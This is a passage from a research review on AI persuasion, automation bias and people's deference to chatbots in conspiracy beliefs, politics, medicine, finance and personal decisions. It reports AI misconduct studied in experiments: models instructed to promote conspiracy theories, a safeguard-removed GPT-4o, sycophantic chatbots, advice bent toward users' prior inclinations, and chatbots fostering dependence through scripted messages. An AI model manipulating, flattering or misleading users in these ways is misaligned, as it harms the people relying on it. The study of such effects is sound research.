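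Belief fell by about 20% among participants who discussed their theory. In the first of the two main studies, it fell by 21%, compared with 1% in the control group, and 27% of those who discussed their theory no longer leaned toward believing it. The researchers followed up after ten days and two months and found no significant rebound. About 14% didn't respond to the follow-up, but the effect remained substantial even assuming they had all returned to their original belief.

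The conversations had only three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. A patient relative could talk for that long, but usually wouldn't know enough to answer a long list of claims about, say, the collapse of a building. The result therefore doesn't show that people gave up their beliefs because an AI outlasted them.

Interaction does seem to add something to the information. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied beliefs about the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, days after it happened. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports that a five-turn conversation with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control conditions that included reading a fact sheet. The effect is modest, but much of the evidence about the event had yet to come out.

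The largest experiments concern politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models that tried to persuade them. Conversations were more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% (2.94 percentage points) for GPT-4o and 52% (3.60 points) for GPT-4.5. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

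The changes in these political opinions faded much more than the changes in conspiracy beliefs did. One possible reason is that the conspiracy conversations rebutted the specific evidence each person relied on, so they had less reason to return to their old beliefs. Someone who hears a good argument about tax policy, by contrast, will soon hear the opposing arguments again.

### Whether patience does the persuading

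A patient advisor might change minds because its manner makes people more receptive, or simply because it has time to give them more facts. The follow-up experiment in *Just the facts* comes closest to separating these explanations. It tested eight versions of the conspiracy dialogue with 1,297 people, varying what participants knew about the AI's purpose and how the AI made its case.

Most of the changes made little difference. The AI still reduced belief when participants knew it aimed to change their minds, when they were told to debate it, when its answers were concise, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. The only version that did not measurably change belief was one in which the AI could use any means of persuasion except counterevidence.

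In Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024), Rand said that the original chatbot was very polite and did a lot to build rapport, but that it worked just as well when the researchers told it to stop and only present the facts. Rand guessed, however, that it would work less well if it were "outright rude". This matters because an impatient advisor is closer to a rude one than to a plain one. The experiments removed friendliness, but none tested a chatbot that showed exasperation, complained about repetition or threatened to leave.

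*Just the facts* also reports that only one of the AI's strategies, its use of reasoning, helped explain how much belief changed. This is weaker evidence, since the AI chose its strategies during each conversation and may have reasoned more with people who were already open to reasons. The comparison between the eight versions doesn't have this problem, because the researchers assigned each participant to a version.

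Other experiments also suggest that what an AI says matters more than how it says it. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert. They also varied whether the AI used a human-like conversational tone. Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference to how much belief fell. If people had been responding to the thought of a tireless machine, the human label should have weakened the effect. But in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an AI discussing economic misconceptions persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

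In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) studied longer exchanges, spoken conversations with GPT-4o that lasted about ten minutes and 16 turns. The 616 participants rated on an 11-point scale whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Compared with people who only recorded their own views, those whose chatbot maintained that feminism had not gone far enough moved toward that view by 0.96 points. A chatbot with the opposite position moved people by 0.38 points. Even a chatbot with no assigned position moved them by 0.37 points toward "not far enough", so an advisor can influence someone without being told to persuade them.

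People whose chatbot was sycophantic felt more aligned with it, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not move detectably more or less than other people's. Between 87% and 98% of the conversations in each group counted as sycophantic, so there were few others to compare them with, and an effect on opinions could have gone unnoticed. Still, how persuaded people felt was a poor guide to whether their opinions had changed.

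In the political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models different persuasion strategies. Models told to provide facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to use deep canvassing shifted opinions less than either. In deep canvassing, campaigners on doorsteps listen at length without judging and ask people about their own experiences. Of the strategies tested, it is probably the closest to patience as a style of persuasion. It may work better for human canvassers because standing on a doorstep and listening takes them some effort.

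Across strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. If the claims caused the persuasion at that rate, GPT-4o would need about ten extra claims to produce its 2.94-point advantage over a written message. That may be too many, because a later version of GPT-4o averaged fewer than ten claims per conversation unless its instructions emphasised information. So some of the advantage probably comes from answering the person's own objections, which a fixed message can't do. Comparing a conversation with a written message that contained the same facts would test this.

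Patient chatbots seem to persuade mainly because they have time to present facts and answer objections. Their patience may also keep people in the conversation. Participants in the political experiments could have left after two turns for the same fee, but they stayed for seven on average. If the chatbot had been irritable, they might have left sooner and so been persuaded less, even if its tone had no effect on how they judged each argument.

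### Early and late turns

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate their belief after every message from GPT-5, which argued against their initial view, usually for four turns. The ratings did not follow the simple formula for repeated advice, in which each reply moves a person by the same share of the remaining distance to the advisor's view. Under that formula, an advisor could persuade almost anyone by continuing long enough.

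The participants fell into two groups. In one, 44 people barely changed their beliefs, moving an average of 0.04 on the paper's normalised scale. The other 40 moved an average of 0.44, mostly early on, then drifted part of the way back before settling. People who resisted at first did not give way as the conversation continued. However, rating a belief after every message may itself make people more consistent, and the conversations lasted only four turns, far fewer than a week of messages would involve.

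Some participants in this research discussed their own decisions, including whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. GPT-5 argued for the side they had not favoured, and over 2 to 10 turns it moved their opinions significantly more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did. A model can therefore sway people's opinions about personal decisions, even though it has far less information about the job than they do.

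Jiang and colleagues also found that opinion changes became rarer as the debate went on. The decline was steeper for people than for the chatbot, which could be swayed for longer. The figures for the late turns include only participants who kept talking, and they may have been the most determined.

Together with the collapse rates in *SPINE*, these results suggest that the opening of a conversation matters most, because the person is still open to argument and the model has faced little pressure. Later turns may do little to change the person's mind but give the model more chances to adopt their view. This inference combines studies of different models and tasks, and no one has followed both sides through a conversation lasting days. If it holds, someone who wants honest criticism of a plan should ask for it at the start, before defending the plan, and write down the main objections.

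### The same method with false claims

AI can talk people into false beliefs as well as out of them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told the AI to argue either for or against the theory. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The ordinary GPT-4o produced similar changes in both directions.

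People rated the AI that promoted the conspiracy theory as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger. Its task was socially easier, since participants had chosen theories they found partly believable. The truth had some advantage in producing large changes in belief, though. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory.

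The false beliefs were also easy to correct. A second conversation, in which the AI rebutted its own false claims, lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. Their confidence rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction. Outside an experiment, however, a misled user may never have a second conversation that corrects the first.

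Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, and the model remained roughly as effective at reducing belief. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote the theories. Developers can therefore make models favour the truth, but in the political experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

Accuracy doesn't remove the problem completely. When GPT-4o was instructed to be accurate, only 5.9% of its claims for the conspiracies were clearly false, but belief in them still rose. A series of mostly true statements can mislead if they all support one side. A chatbot making the case for quitting a job could accurately describe the long hours, the difficult manager and the number of vacancies elsewhere, but leave out the pension.

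## Accepting answers without checking them

A chatbot can mislead someone with a single wrong reply, such as one about a notice period, if the person never checks the contract. Psychologists were studying this kind of mistake long before machines could hold a conversation.

### Automation bias in simulated cockpits

In the 1990s, as computers took over more of the monitoring in aircraft, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues tested how people work with automated aids in flight simulations. They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't report it, from commission errors, in which people follow the machine's instruction even though other instruments contradict it.

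In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), students flew a simplified simulation while monitoring several gauges. Some had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid could be wrong. When the aid failed to report a problem, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% of the time for students without it. When it gave a wrong instruction, they followed it about 65% of the time. Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a 1998 simulator study. They shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though the other engine readings were normal, and many later remembered signs of fire that had not been there.

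In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), two-person crews missed problems that the automated aid didn't report (omission errors) and followed its wrong instructions (commission errors) about as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This may be because people can question an instruction they are given, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid is silent.

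These aids only displayed short messages, so they showed no patience, warmth or fluency. Saving effort is enough to explain most of the errors, because the students had several things to watch and the aid let them stop watching one of them.

### Checking an answer by asking again

People can question a chatbot, which they can't do with a cockpit aid. They can ask where an answer comes from, whether it applies in their country and whether the chatbot is sure. Asking takes almost no effort, and a patient chatbot always answers. But its replies come from the same source as the answer the person is trying to check.

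Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's answer about the notice period has an 80% chance of being right. When the person asks "are you sure?", the chatbot confirms 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. A confirmation should raise the person's confidence from 80% to only about 82%. Now suppose the person checks the contract instead, and that a hurried reader would conclude that it supports 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If the person concludes that the contract supports the answer, their confidence should rise to about 97%.

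Asking a patient AI advisor again is a weaker check than reading the source, but it could be so easy that people skip the source. A colleague in the personnel office would probably tell someone who asked a fourth time to look in the contract. Patience could also help, because a person may notice a mistake in an explanation only after asking several questions.

### When one answer is enough

Some of the strongest recent effects appear before the user asks a follow-up question. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants received six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that are seldom described online and a model that nearly always got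 them wrong, so that following the AI would rarely help.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 6%. In a replication with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the later experiments, when no money was at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Since people with AI got fewer answers right in total, using it must have led some of them to miss questions they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, it averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

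Patience can't explain these results, because the AI gave one short reply to each question and participants had no way to ask another. In the last experiment, the share of declined questions fell from 35% to 1% even when the reply appeared without anyone requesting it. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether people trusted the AI, were persuaded by its fluency or simply found it easier to commit to an answer that was already there. No group received the same wrong answers from a person or a website, so the experiments don't show that AI is unusual in this respect. They were also an extreme case, because several leading models often got most of these questions right, and following those models would usually have been sensible.

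In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people a chatbot they could question as much as they liked. Participants solved seven problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Of the 359 people in the first experiment, 238 had access to GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to some problems and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

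People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems, while those with it solved 71.0% when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. People with the chatbot were also more confident overall, and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of wrong answers rose. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

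The 79.8% figure probably overstates the surrender, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer unaided. The drop of 14 percentage points in accuracy is a better measure of the harm, though it includes problems on which people never opened the chat. Everyone with the chatbot had the same freedom to question it, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of patience. It does show that being able to ask unlimited questions gives people little protection when the chatbot has been set up to be wrong.

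### What time, money and feedback change

If people accept answers to save effort, they should check less when time is short and more when mistakes matter more. In a second experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per problem. These participants did not consult the chatbot more often, but when they consulted it and it was wrong, they rejected its answer and found the right one on only 6.2% of problems, compared with 19.7% across all the experiments.

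In a third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and also followed slightly more of its correct ones, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Because they received both rewards and feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

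Marcoccia and colleagues tested financial incentives without feedback. Some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the results of three experiments as percentages of the questions.

| Outcome and experiment | No AI, no money | No AI, money | AI, no money | AI, money |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
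| Declined: payment rule given once | 17 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Declined: rule repeated each time | 32 | 41 | 2 | 8 |
| Declined: rule repeated, AI answer shown automatically | 35 | 39 | 1 | 7 |
| Correct: payment rule given once | 28 | 33 | 10 | 17 |
| Correct: rule repeated each time | 28 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Correct: rule repeated, AI answer shown automatically | 27 | 27 | 7 | 14 |

Putting money at stake made people consult the AI less often and get more answers right when they had access to it, but they still declined far fewer questions than people without AI. In the experiment that repeated the rule and showed AI answers only on request, people with AI and money at stake got 16% of questions right, declined 8% and got 76% wrong. They lost about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI. People with AI also remained overconfident when money was at stake.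 In the experiment that measured confidence, it was 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without among people playing for money.

These results fit the cockpit research, in which people made fewer such errors when they were accountable for their accuracy. People therefore seem to skip checking partly to save effort. A decision about a job involves far more than 10 cents, which should lead people to check more. But feedback usually comes late, and someone given the wrong notice period may learn of the mistake only after resigning.

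### Whether questioning the assistant helps

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), by Jones, Wong and colleagues, reports four experiments in which people could argue with their advisor. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them. The researchers told the advisor which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, always wrong or right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's original answer.

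In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 95% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the two assistants persuaded 90% and 89%, respectively. Participants were very unsure of their answers to these final questions, and the researchers estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance in the first experiment.

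In the third experiment, which was a harder test, the final question for each of the 420 students was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. Some students discussed the question with the assistant, while others saw only a one-line statement of its answer. The table shows the percentage who switched to the wrong answer.

| Assistant's earlier advice | Conversation, with feedback | Conversation, no feedback | One line, with feedback | One line, no feedback |
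| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always right | 67 | 38 | 25 | 19 |
| Always wrong | 21 | 48 | 6 | 16 |

The difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Without feedback, then, students had not learned to distrust an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row.

Conversations persuaded 42% of the students overall, compared with 17% for a single line, but the assistants' patience probably doesn't explain the difference. The conversations added explanations, and in the first experiment they took only about six messages and just over a minute. Longer conversations were not more persuasive, and in the second experiment they were slightly less so. People with doubts may have kept talking for longer, which could hide an effect of length, but there is no sign that the assistants wore people down.

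The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisors on the same task. GPT-5 persuaded people to accept its answer in 83% of conversations, and human advisors did so in 65%. GPT-5 was already ahead in the first conversation, before a human advisor had much reason to tire. Both sent a similar number of messages at a similar pace, but GPT-5's messages were about four times as long and much more likely to include mathematics. Fluency and apparent knowledge explain its advantage better than patience does.

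Questioning did help some people. In conversations pooled from all four experiments, Jones and colleagues found that AI advisors were more persuasive when they defended the truth, but only if the participant already had a confident opinion. The estimated advantage of defending the truth was about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% confident and only 1 point with those who were 50% confident. Someone who has worked in payroll might catch a wrong notice period by questioning the chatbot, but someone who has never read an employment contract probably wouldn't.

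These advisors were also instructed to defend their errors, whereas an ordinary chatbot may correct itself. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) showed 199 people a chatbot's answers to six factual questions, half of them wrong. Participants could message the chatbot, search the web or use other AI tools, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. They were somewhat more likely to be right on questions where they sent the chatbot more messages than usual. The researchers had deliberately selected the wrong first answers, but a live chatbot with web search wrote the follow-up replies. Asking again can therefore help, at least when the first answer was a chance error.

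Almost 60% of participants in the study never messaged the chatbot, so most made no use of its patience. Those who trusted chatbots more in general were more likely to message this one and less likely to consult other sources. We would expect this pattern if easy questioning replaces independent checking, but the pattern was linked to trust, and the study did not vary the chatbot's patience.

### Warmth and agreement

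Yazan and colleagues also varied the chatbot's warmth. Half of the participants used a neutral chatbot, and the others used one that gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!". The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. The researchers emphasise this result because the effect was not statistically significant for right answers. But the two estimates were almost the same, at 2.1 and 1.9 times the odds, so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether the answer is right or wrong.

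The warm style had no detectable effect on whether people checked the answers. It seems to have influenced them later, when they had to choose between conflicting sources. Both chatbots were equally ready to keep answering, so patience can't explain the difference.

### Doctors who accept or reject advice

Expertise only partly protects people from accepting wrong answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians, whose accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with a language model. Physicians deferred to the AI more when its answer came with a source that seemed to support it. When a physician was wrong and the AI was right, the physician adopted its answer 34% of the time without such a source and 77% with one. When the physician was right and the AI was wrong, such a source cut the share who kept their own answer from 92%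 to 35%.

The participants themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those inclined to agree with the answer may have judged generously. Even so, the pattern suggests that doctors respond to signs of evidence, which can accompany a wrong answer as easily as a right one. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a similar problem in a study by Jabbour and colleagues. Systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not eliminate the harm.

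Physicians also made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. The 34% figure means that, without a supporting source, physicians who were wrong did this about two-thirds of the time. *AI Consilium* also cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. GPT-4 performed strongly alone, so the doctors evidently did not make full use of it.

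Rejecting advice that lacks a good justification can be wise. Physicians in *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) were often sceptical because they couldn't see how a model had gathered the evidence for its conclusion. In one case, the model suggested a large infusion of fluid for a patient with acute kidney injury after heart failure, though that much fluid could dangerously strain the heart. An AI with unlimited patience could explain its reasons as often as a doctor asked, but that would help only if the doctor could check those reasons independently.

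Underreliance is common outside medicine too, and an advisor's unlimited patience can't help people who choose not to consult it. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people typically move only about a third of the way toward another person's advice (a weight of advice of roughly 0.33). Of the 485 people in Shaw and Nave's time-pressure experiment, 170 used the chatbot once or not at all. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, 82 of the 199 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected more of its wrong answers but also more of its right ones.

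### How to isolate patience

An experiment comparing a patient chatbot with one that complains about repeated questions should separate the effect of tone from the effect of extra explanations. If people ask the patient chatbot more questions, they will also read more explanations, which could change their minds whatever the tone. In one version of the experiment, everyone should therefore ask the same five questions and receive the same answers. Wherever one chatbot complained, the other would add a friendly remark of the same length. In another version, people could ask as often as they liked, but later answers would only reword earlier ones.

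Researchers would also have to keep several other features the same:

- which answers are right and which are wrong, and whether the chatbot sticks to them
- the length, speed and confidence of the replies, and any sources they cite
- when the chatbot is available
- what participants know about it, and any payment or feedback they receive

Warmth is the hardest feature to keep constant, because an irritated remark also sounds cold. A third chatbot could answer every repeated question in a flat tone without complaint. If people treated it like the friendly, patient chatbot and unlike the irritated one, patience would be a more likely cause than warmth. A fourth could politely stop answering after five answers, which would separate the effect of irritation from the effect of refusing further help.

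Participants would need a reliable source to check answers against, such as a fictional employee's contract, and opening it would have to take the same effort in every group. Researchers could record whether people opened it before asking the chatbot again, and whether they followed wrong answers and accepted right ones. The questions would have to be hard enough, and the sessions long enough, for people to want to repeat themselves.

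If patience replaces independent checking, people with the patient chatbot should ask more questions, open the contract less often and follow more wrong answers. If patience gives them time to find mistakes, they should reject more wrong answers, especially on subjects they know something about. Either effect could be small, because most people in the film experiments had stopped saying "I don't know" after a single reply, before an advisor's patience could matter.

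## Large personal decisions: who decides, and how well

Someone who takes a chatbot's advice about a job may still make the decision themselves, and the decision may be good or bad either way. Researchers have usually measured separately whether people act on the advice, whether they let the chatbot decide, and whether they decide better.

### Whether people act on the advice

The most direct evidence comes from a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 people from a sample representative of the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% returned and reported what they had done.

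Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The chatbot also made suggestions to the hobby group, and 59.5% of that group said they had followed them. The 75.6% figure may therefore partly reflect how readily people answer yes to such a question, or how easy the suggestions were to try.

People did not become much more cautious when more was at stake. AI graders estimated how consequential, reversible and time-consuming the advice was, but these estimates did not reliably predict who followed it. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. A breakdown by topic gives somewhat lower figures throughout, with 73.0% following advice on health and 64.8% on careers, perhaps because taking more walks is easier than changing jobs.

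These are self-reports, and most of the problems were fairly minor. Someone who discussed leaving a job and later "followed the advice" may have updated a CV rather than resigned.

The trial did not vary patience, and a friend could easily have talked for 20 minutes. Like the experiments by Jones and colleagues, it found no sign that longer questioning wore people down. Participants who sent more messages, asked more questions and raised more objections were not detectably more likely to follow the advice.

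When researchers observe the decision itself, people tend to move only part of the way toward the advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees with workplace pensions to divide an imaginary balance among eleven investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each person then saw one of two AI-generated portfolios, one riskier than the other, and could revise their own. Of the 81% who revised, 95% moved toward the portfolio they had seen, by about half of the suggested change on average.

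Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final portfolios. This is similar to how far people typically move toward another person's advice, which is about a third of the way, though the measures are not identical. A short explanation of the recommendation made no detectable difference. Participants couldn't question the AI, so its patience could not have affected the results.

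The pension result and the 75.6% figure are compatible, because someone who moves a third of the way toward a recommended portfolio could truthfully say they had followed the advice.

### A live comparison with human advisors

People often follow human advisors partly to avoid offending them, so they might follow a chatbot less. Testing this requires both kinds of advisor. The closest comparison so far is Maier and colleagues' experiment on splitting a £97 lottery prize with a malaria charity. The final sample of 572 included the people who served as advisors.

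Participants gave an average of £25.8 after talking to the AI, £28.3 after talking to a person and £30.4 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but based on the published figures, AI advice could have lowered the average donation by as much as about £10 or raised it by as much as about £1, compared with no advice.

The gap in ratings was much larger. People rated the AI more than 0.9 standard deviations above the human advisors on how rational, trustworthy and convincing it was. But the AI had also written about eight times as much, which gave people far more to rate.

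Only 64% of those with a human advisor believed they were talking to a human, although the researchers had told everyone the truth. The donation results were the same among those who believed it. Even so, some of the low ratings for human advisors came from people who thought they were talking to an unusually terse chatbot.

The donations may have been similar because the AI and human advisors recommended almost the same amount, averaging £36.7 for the AI and £35.9 for the humans when they named a figure. Yet when the researchers put the decision to the same model directly, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, it seems to have adapted to what the person was already inclined to do. Someone consulting it about a job might likewise get a recommendation strongly influenced by their own first message, and then see little reason to change their plans.

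People who rate advice lower can also be influenced by it more. In the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, people whose first ranking differed more from the AI's moved more toward it, even though they judged the AI's advice less correct.

### Whether people hand over the decision

Researchers have to look for signs of deference in what people ask for. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of three scales.

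One scale covered false beliefs that the AI might create or confirm. Another covered moral judgments that the user left to the AI, such as whether a partner was a bad person. A third covered actions and decisions that depend on the user's own values. On the third scale, asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, regularly delegating some significant decisions as moderate, and delegating many decisions across different areas of life as severe.

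Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, involving false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe delegation of moral judgments and severe delegation of decisions were less common, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Ratings of moderate or higher on at least one scale were much more common for personal subjects. They occurred in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in fewer than 1% of those on software.

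These ratings measure a risk. Sharma and colleagues call most of their findings "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user values or does next. They also note that deferring to someone is not harmful in itself. A patient who lets a doctor choose between two similar drugs may be acting in line with their own values.

The decisions people delegated to Claude were most often about personal relationships, followed by careers and money. Many people wanted exact words to send. In one group of conversations, Claude wrote romantic messages with emojis over 50 to 100 or more exchanges and told users to wait three or four hours before replying. The users sent the messages with few or no changes and came back for the next one. Other users asked whether to leave a partner and accepted a firm answer. At the extreme, people asked Claude whether to shower or eat first.

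Few friends would keep this up for a hundred exchanges, so patience is a more plausible cause here than in a 20-minute trial. Users usually delegated to about the same degree throughout a conversation, returning for instructions at each new step. This suggests that patience may matter more because it lets people defer in small ways dozens of times than because it leads them to defer more and more. But patience may not be the only cause, since Claude also supplied finished scripts and confident verdicts. An equally patient advisor could have asked what the user wanted to say.

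Some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 in a sample of this size. The true number is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the chatbot.

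The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with at least moderate potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users had evidently acted, or judged someone, in a way they regretted, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. People who leave ratings are not typical users, and some may like being told what to do. Still, a company that trained its model on these ratings would be rewarding advice before anyone knew how it turned out.

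Money is the other area where researchers have measured delegation on a large scale. In *From Information to Delegation* (2026), Bilal, Giovagnini and colleagues at the consultancy Stripe Partners studied the ChatGPT and Gemini histories of 6,304 people in the United States and India from August to October 2025. They sorted conversations about financial services by the role the user gave the AI. The table shows the percentage of these conversations in which each role appeared. One conversation could involve several roles.

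| Role of the AI | Example of a request | US | India |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inform | "How does compound interest work?" | 63.5 | 72.1 |
| Shape a decision | "Should I refinance?" | 58.6 | 49.7 |
| Act for the user | "Cancel my Ocado subscription" | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The table doesn't quite support Bilal and colleagues' conclusion that the final decision remains with users. Very few people asked the AI to act, but most chatbots at the time had little ability to move anyone's money. Someone who asks "Should I refinance?" is asking for a verdict, and a person who always follows the answer has handed over the decision, even if they fill in the forms themselves. Cheng and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about deference because they examined the wording of each request. They found that people asked for verdicts more often when they knew they were talking to an AI.

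### Decisions with a right answer

Whether AI advice improves decisions is easiest to study when experts can agree on the best choice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what they would do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each problem. Some participants used one of three chatbots from 2024, and the others chose whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

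Participants with a chatbot chose the right course of action no more often than those without one, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition. The drop from 95% to less than 35% that Science News reported comes from this trial. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, and many participants then left it out of their final answers.

Participants could send as many messages as they liked, but they often did not take advantage of the chatbots' patience. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the chatbot needed, and in nine of those 16, the user never mentioned any further symptoms. The chatbots were also inconsistent. When two users sent very similar descriptions of bleeding around the brain, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. However,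 the participants were playing a part, and someone with a real headache may describe it more fully.

Other people's opinions can also affect the advice when a person mentions them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, in which some descriptions mentioned that family or friends had played down the symptoms. In borderline cases, this shifted the recommendations considerably, mostly toward less urgent care. Someone who writes "my husband says it's nothing" may therefore get advice that repeats the husband's opinion when they wanted a second one. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), the same test found that ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have handled at home. However, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured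 triage failure* (2026) argues that such figures depend partly on how the test presents its cases.

Two meta-analyses cover fields beyond medicine. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments, mostly on older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), they used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI. The table gives the average differences in performance, in standard deviations.

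| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

A difference of 0.53 means that the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it, if scores follow a bell curve. But people with AI did worse, on average, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. They must sometimes have rejected good advice or accepted bad advice. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) notes that in the 2024 analysis the losses were in decision-making, while people and AI did better together at creating content such as text and images.

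The results varied widely between experiments, and only 171 of the 1,955 measurements in the newer analysis also tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage, so they may have missed mistakes by the AI agents. Still, two largely separate sets of studies support the same conclusion.

Trials with doctors fit this pattern, and one suggests that the benefit takes extra time. In that trial, described in *AI Consilium*, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors without it but spent longer on them. They did not reliably beat GPT-4 alone.

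Financial advice is harder to score because people reasonably differ in how much risk they want. In the pension experiment, the riskier recommendation led people to hold riskier portfolios with higher expected returns. It made no detectable difference to their Sharpe ratio, which measures expected return relative to risk. Both recommendations came from OpenAI models given identical information, so how much risk people took depended partly on which model advised them.

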